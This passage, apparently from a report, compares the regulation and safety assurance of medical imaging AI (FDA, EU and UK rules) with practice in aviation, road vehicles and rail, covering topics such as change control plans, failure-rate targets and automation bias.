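The table is weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the difference in recall risk shrinks a great deal once the researchers allow for other characteristics of the devices. The estimated risk for devices with no information about a study was then 1.39 times that for devices with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The type of device matters more. For example, a manufacturer may recall a CT scanner that contains AI software because of a mechanical or electrical fault unrelated to the AI.

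Ren and colleagues also compared the recalls with reports in MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Problems with how people used the device appeared for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other type of problem. They were associated with about three times the risk of recall, though this interval also includes no effect (0.97 to 10.71). The association cannot show that such reports predict recalls, because the analysis does not account for whether the problem emerged before or after the recall, and a European safety notice may only announce the same correction as the US recall. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found neither a report in MAUDE nor a European notice.

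## How the requirements differ from those in aviation, road vehicles and rail

Industries differ widely in what a manufacturer must show before a regulator allows its product onto the market. An aircraft maker must argue that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The maker of a pneumothorax triage product usually has to show that the product performs about as well as a similar one already on sale.

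### How the FDA reviews imaging software

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and asks for more evidence in the higher classes. Radiology triage software is in class II, where a manufacturer normally has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already on the US market. If a moderate-risk product has no predicate, the FDA can create a new device type and write special controls that every later product of that type must meet.

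The FDA did this for triage software in 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for signs of stroke on CT scans. The special controls require manufacturers to describe the algorithm, write the test protocol in advance and show that the device provides effective triage, for example through its sensitivity and specificity, but they set no minimum for either. Viz.ai tested against a goal of 80% for both, which the FDA accepted. Software that only just reached 80% sensitivity would miss 200 pneumothoraces a year in the invented group of hospitals, which tolerates 40.

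Special controls can take years to reach the published regulations. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA published the classification of software that analyses images from a swallowed camera almost three years after the classification took effect. The controls for that software address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks.

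### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

US manufacturers normally need a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This burdens developers of learned models, who can retrain them in days. Vara, for example, updated its mammography software ten times during the PRAIM study. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a series of changes once, together with the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

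A plan for the invented triage software might let the manufacturer retrain the model for a new X-ray detector if the new version flags at least 294 of 300 CT-confirmed pneumothoraces, the minimum needed to show a sensitivity of at least 96% with 95% confidence. Extending the software to children would normally need a new submission because it changes the intended use.

Such a plan depends on its test, and repeated attempts weaken the test. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 96% has about a 4% chance of flagging at least 294 of 300. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one scores that well is about 35%. If it reuses the same images, the developers can also unintentionally tune the model to them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a higher score after each failure.

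The FDA's broader guidance on the life cycle of AI devices is still a draft from January 2025, and the agency put finishing it on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Both documents contain recommendations, so a manufacturer may use another method if it can satisfy the reviewers.

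### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A change control plan needs a fixed test, which is hard to write for a model that produces free text. In 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to two such products for chest radiographs, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq. Both draft a preliminary report for a radiologist to review. The designation is meant to speed up development and FDA review, but does not allow the product to be sold.

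In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper describes. The paper classifies each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The examples in this table are invented.

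| Activity | Example for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | States that the radiograph may show a pneumothorax |
| Directs action | Tells the emergency doctor to order a CT now |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Orders the CT, which the doctor can cancel |
| Acts autonomously | Issues a report of "normal" that no person checks |

The consequences of an error depend on the patient, since a small pneumothorax in a stable adult is much less dangerous than one that is compressing the heart. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. For software that decides whether a patient needs more urgent care, the FDA is considering errors of escalating too often as well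 as too rarely. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and loss of trust among the harms of escalating too often.

Manufacturers cannot yet use the two axes to determine what they must do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not linked the axes to classes I to III or said how much evidence each combination would need.

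The FDA is considering a competence assessment before sale, modelled on how doctors qualify. Manufacturers would first run the finished device through benchmarks in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty and performing consistently across groups of patients. They would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods, ranging from a retrospective test on real patients' data to a prospective study. The argument is that nobody can test every possible input, and medical schools do not test doctors on every possible patient either.

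The comparison with doctors is seriously flawed because an examiner can assume that a doctor who describes a pneumothorax correctly has looked at the radiograph, but cannot assume this of a model. In Lotfinia and colleagues' experiment, a language model that never received the image outscored two models that did. Benchmarks would therefore have to include tests that examiners would not give a doctor, such as swapping the radiograph. In aviation, pilots qualify by demonstrating competence, while the autopilot has to meet written requirements.

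In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the even more basic criticism that the FDA has not discussed how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation under new names. Both need acceptance criteria, which should come from the device's requirements, so Lenz thinks requirements should arguably be discussed before risk and testing. She is right, because an examiner cannot set a pass mark for "drafts an acceptable report" without first deciding which omissions are unacceptable.

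When an output has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with what a median clinician would do. How well a median clinician performs depends on the cases. In a study that Steiner and Shetty described, radiologists missed far more pneumothoraces in one set of images than in the other. The clinicians therefore have to read the same cases as the device. The FDA would also allow a language model to grade the answers if it is independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the model under test. Even an independent model may make the same mistakes as the model under test, because both may have learned them from similar data.

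The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions for manufacturers, strongly supports this because studies before launch are expensive and cover only one version of a product. Monitoring can find failures that earlier tests miss, but patients bear the risk in the meantime. A hospital may not learn for two years that a product missed a breast cancer. The exchange is easier to justify for a product like pneumothorax triage, where a radiologist's report soon shows most misses. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted this exchange in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

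More than 500 comments arrived, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to draft formal guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The class is IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body (an organisation designated by a member state for this purpose) must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the software can be sold.

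The EU's AI Act also treats AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body as high-risk. The manufacturer must use data that are representative and as free of errors as possible, keep logs, and design the product so that users can stay aware of automation bias. The product must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions. The Act leaves the choice of level to the manufacturer and the notified body, much as the FDA's special controls do.

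These duties were due to begin for medical devices in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, they begin earlier, on 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation still covers imaging software in the meantime.

The Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to medical devices, but for aircraft, road vehicles and trains it only tells EU law-makers to take those requirements into account when they write rules for each industry. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the second group. Manufacturers would then meet AI requirements mainly through the device rules, which would avoid duplicate paperwork. But the protection would depend on someone adding those requirements to the device rules.

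The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on older EU law, and it also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. In June 2025, it strengthened the duty to monitor devices after sale. In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, manufacturers and regulators work through problems with real products. The MHRA also set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare in 2025.

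England also has two mandatory standards for health software that resemble transport practice more closely than anything the FDA requires. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the software to do the same for its own site. DCB0160 matters for imaging because the hospital decides who sees a flag and what they do next.

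### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities classify a failure by its worst plausible effect. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A hazardous failure, which would seriously reduce safety margins or kill a few people, must have a probability below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

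Aviation engineers treat programming errors in ordinary software as design mistakes and control them by following a strict process. They do not have to demonstrate a failure rate for the software itself. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers must trace each requirement to code and show that the tests exercise every decision in that code. This works poorly for a neural network, whose code is mostly multiplication and addition and contains hardly any such decisions. A test can therefore run all the code without revealing anything about how the network recognises a runway.

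The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Its 2024 guidance extends the V-model into a W. Developers derive requirements for the data, train the model and test it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because rounding or different hardware can change its outputs. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which contains technical specifications and guidance on how to meet them.

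The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Its first edition covers models trained by supervised learning before use, as most triage software is. Under both the draft standard and EASA's proposal, engineers are asked to state the operational design domain and the data requirements in detail. This lets an assessor see what they assumed, but it does not remove the grounding problem.

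### Three standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For the most critical functions, it also sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The current edition, from 2018, has no method specific to learned models.

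A pedestrian detector can fail without any malfunction, for example when low sun dazzles the camera. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. It requires engineers to find the "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness and to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. A skin fold is a triggering condition for pneumothorax software because the X-ray detector and the computer both work as intended.

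ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both standards to AI. It describes how to derive safety requirements for a model, manage its data and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to publish than a full standard. ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years.

None of these standards is a law. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, while in the US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping defines adequate human performance, which the standards do not. For a car that cuts in ahead, it models a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If this driver could avoid the collision, the system must avoid it too.

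### Recent work in rail

EU rail law lets a company justify a significant change by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the new system with an existing one that is safe enough, or estimating the risk explicitly. If the company estimates the risk explicitly, the law sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour for failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. An independent body checks the company's argument.

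Driverless metros have run since the 1980s with very little object recognition. Operators fence the track, put doors along the platforms and detect other trains through the signalling system. Requiring a car to detect any obstacle, rather than pedestrians specifically, also reduces the need for recognition, but metros go further by keeping most obstacles off the track.

Regional trains run on open track, so a driverless one needs to recognise people, animals and fallen trees. The German project safe.trAIn, which Siemens Mobility led from 2022, looked for ways to show that AI can do this safely. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 990 metres to stop, so the camera would have to recognise a person almost a kilometre away. Human drivers often cannot stop in time either. A company could therefore argue that software need only perform as well as a driver, or the authorities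 could demand that it prevent collisions that no driver could.

The rail software standard EN 50128 advised against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software. Its replacement, EN 50716 (2023), includes guidance on machine learning, but this is less detailed than ISO/PAS 8800 or EASA's learning assurance.

### The four domains compared

| | Medical imaging | Aviation | Road vehicles | Rail |
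|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the concept | Professional bodies; the manufacturer chooses the wording | International rules fix runway markings and signs | The law fixes signs; nobody defines pedestrians | Rail companies fix signals; nobody defines obstacles |
| When the answer is known | Minutes to years | Usually during the flight | Usually within seconds | Usually within a minute |
| How people judge failure | Against a similar product or human readers | Absolute rate per flight hour | Hardware rates; a competent driver | An absolute rate, an existing system or a code |
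| Time to intervene | Minutes to months | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Often less than the train needs to stop |
| Randomised trials | Possible for common outcomes | Impractical for crashes | Practical only for frequent events, such as hard braking | Impractical for collisions |
| How updates gain approval | New submission or change plan in the US; notified body in the EU | Authority approves major changes | Authority in the EU; manufacturer in the US | Independent body assesses significant changes |
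| Who monitors | Manufacturers and hospitals | Airlines, manufacturers, authorities and accident investigators | Manufacturers and authorities | Operators, authorities and accident investigators |

Medicine can allow more time for human intervention than driving does, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it. A radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary, while the UN lane-keeping regulation normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. But when a triage model misses a case, it produces no warning, so the patient stays in the queue and nobody knows to correct the error.

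Randomised trials are impractical in transport because accidents are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a driving system halves deaths, a trial would need about 50 deaths in the control group. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), each group would have to drive about 4.5 billion miles. Trials are feasible in medicine partly because the outcomes they aim to reduce are more common. Even so, MASAI needed 105,915 women to compare interval cancers, because there were only 93 among the 52,872 women in the control group.

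Manufacturers in every domain find updates difficult, for different reasons. An aircraft maker has to reassess the parts of the system that depend on a changed component. A car maker can send new software to a million vehicles overnight, so a fault can spread before anyone notices it. The FDA's change plans and the AI Act both let manufacturers describe changes in advance. Under the Act, changes to a continuously learning model do not count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer described them at the first assessment.

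### One in a billion hours and one missed cancer in four

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident records. Authorities estimated that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure

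Testing cannot demonstrate this. The rule of three requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day about 820 years. Any change to the software would in principle require the count of hours to start again from zero.

Engineers reach the limit by combining parts. Suppose a learned component gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 hours, and a conventional program checks each answer against other instruments. If the check overlooks one dangerous answer in 100,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation assumes that the check fails independently of the model, so engineers have to show that fog, for example, will not make both fail. In imaging, the check is usually a radiologist, who is much less effective. The hypothetical reader in the earlier automation-bias calculation overlooks 35% of the pneumothoraces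 that the software does not flag, and so reduces misses by a factor of about three, compared with 100,000 for the program.

Breast screening accepts much higher rates. In MASAI's control group, about one cancer in four appeared between screening rounds, although two radiologists had read each mammogram. The programme continued despite this, and the trial's designers considered an increase of up to 20% in such cancers tolerable.

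The two figures measure different things. A faulty flight-control system kills people who would otherwise have landed safely, whereas a woman whose cancer is missed by screening already had the cancer and would also have found it later without screening. Screening can therefore do more good than harm even if it misses a quarter of cancers. An absolute limit borrowed from aviation would be unworkable here. At 10⁻⁹ per radiograph, the hospital group with 100,000 radiographs a year could miss only one pneumothorax in 10,000 years, which no radiologist or confirming test could achieve.

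This argument covers only harm that the software fails to prevent. Medical software can also cause harm, for example if a false "normal" persuades a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have found. That patient, like the passenger in the faulty aircraft, would have been better off without the product. A requirement for a product that influences readers should therefore limit these new errors separately, even when the total number of errors falls.

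Comparing each new product with an existing one can let small losses accumulate. Suppose a regulator accepts a product as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the predicate's. If each new product is two points worse than the last, the fifth successor to a product with 96% sensitivity will have 86%, although every one passed its comparison. An absolute minimum, even a modest one, would prevent this. The regulator would have to test each product on a common set of cases, because sensitivities measured on different sets of images are not comparable.

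### Is medicine easier to specify?

Concepts are easier to specify and verify in medicine than in road vehicles in several respects. Manufacturers can draw on agreed vocabularies such as BI-RADS, a CT or a biopsy can often confirm a finding, and medical images vary less than scenes from a moving car.

A good definition does not guarantee reliable labels. The two panels in Duggan and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on pneumothorax, even though it is clearly defined as air between the lung and the chest wall. Almost everyone recognises a pedestrian in a clear photograph, although nobody has written down a complete definition. A car company can therefore buy thousands of dependable labels from people with little training, whereas a developer of imaging software needs several radiologists for each image and may still need a CT scan.

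Errors also take longer to discover in medicine. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them within seconds, and the company can examine the recording that day. By the time a screening programme has counted its interval cancers, the manufacturer may have replaced the model.

Whether medicine is the easier domain therefore depends on which concepts are compared. Many objects that aircraft and train systems must recognise are easier to specify than anything in radiology, because people made them to a written specification. International rules fix the colour, size and position of runway markings, so an engineer can measure a real runway and know what should appear in a camera image. A "No Entry" sign is also made to a design, unlike a lung edge. Kidney volume is nearly as well defined as these objects, followed by CT-confirmed pneumothorax, which is easier to define than a pedestrian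 but harder to label. "Normal radiograph" is probably harder to specify than a pedestrian, because it has neither an agreed definition nor a single confirming test.

### What each domain could borrow

Medical regulators could adopt controllability from ISO 26262, which puts a hazard in its least controllable group if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed 33% of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal when its result stayed on file. The experiment was too small to give a firm rate, but even the lower end of the interval, 21% missed, would put the hazard in the least controllable group. A manufacturer that relies on a radiologist reading every image as a safeguard should have to measure how often the radiologist catches the software's mistakes.

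A rule from rail law could apply to changes that hospitals make themselves. A rail operator must decide whether a change to its own equipment is significant, even if the supplier of a connected system has changed nothing. In the Scottish screening service, a software update on the mammography machines tripled Mia's recall rate, although Mia itself had not changed. A similar duty would have required the service to assess whether the update would affect Mia before installing it. Because a product's results can depend on local equipment, it would also help to adapt EASA's second round of verification, which is done on the computer that will run the model. A hospital could test each product on its own scanners before anyone acts on the results.

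Aviation also investigates accidents better than medicine does. Flight recorders preserve a record of what happened, and investigators independent of the regulator publish the causes without assigning blame. In contrast, most of the adverse-event reports in Babic and colleagues' study of medical devices lacked basic details. Imaging software could store the image, its score, the threshold and the version of every program involved, and keep them for years instead of the 30 days in the FAMOS study. In 2017 England set up a national body, modelled partly on air accident investigation, to investigate patient safety incidents, so hospitals there already have an example to build on.

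Like medical researchers, transport companies could have several people label difficult scenes independently and report how often they disagree, especially for reflections, cyclists pushing bicycles and people half hidden by cars. They could also copy the design of Bernstein's reader study by giving train supervisors or pilots in a simulator some deliberately wrong outputs and counting how many they accept. This is safer than waiting for the software to make such mistakes in service.

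Predetermined change plans might also suit aviation and rail, where requiring approval for each new version of a model could discourage companies from correcting known weaknesses. The plans would have to be narrower than in medicine, where a hospital can compare a new triage model with radiologists' reports within days and withdraw it if misses increase. Airlines cannot wait for crashes to find out that an update was a mistake, so their plans would need to rely on tests before installation and on frequent, harmless warning signs, such as disagreement between the camera and the aircraft's other instruments.
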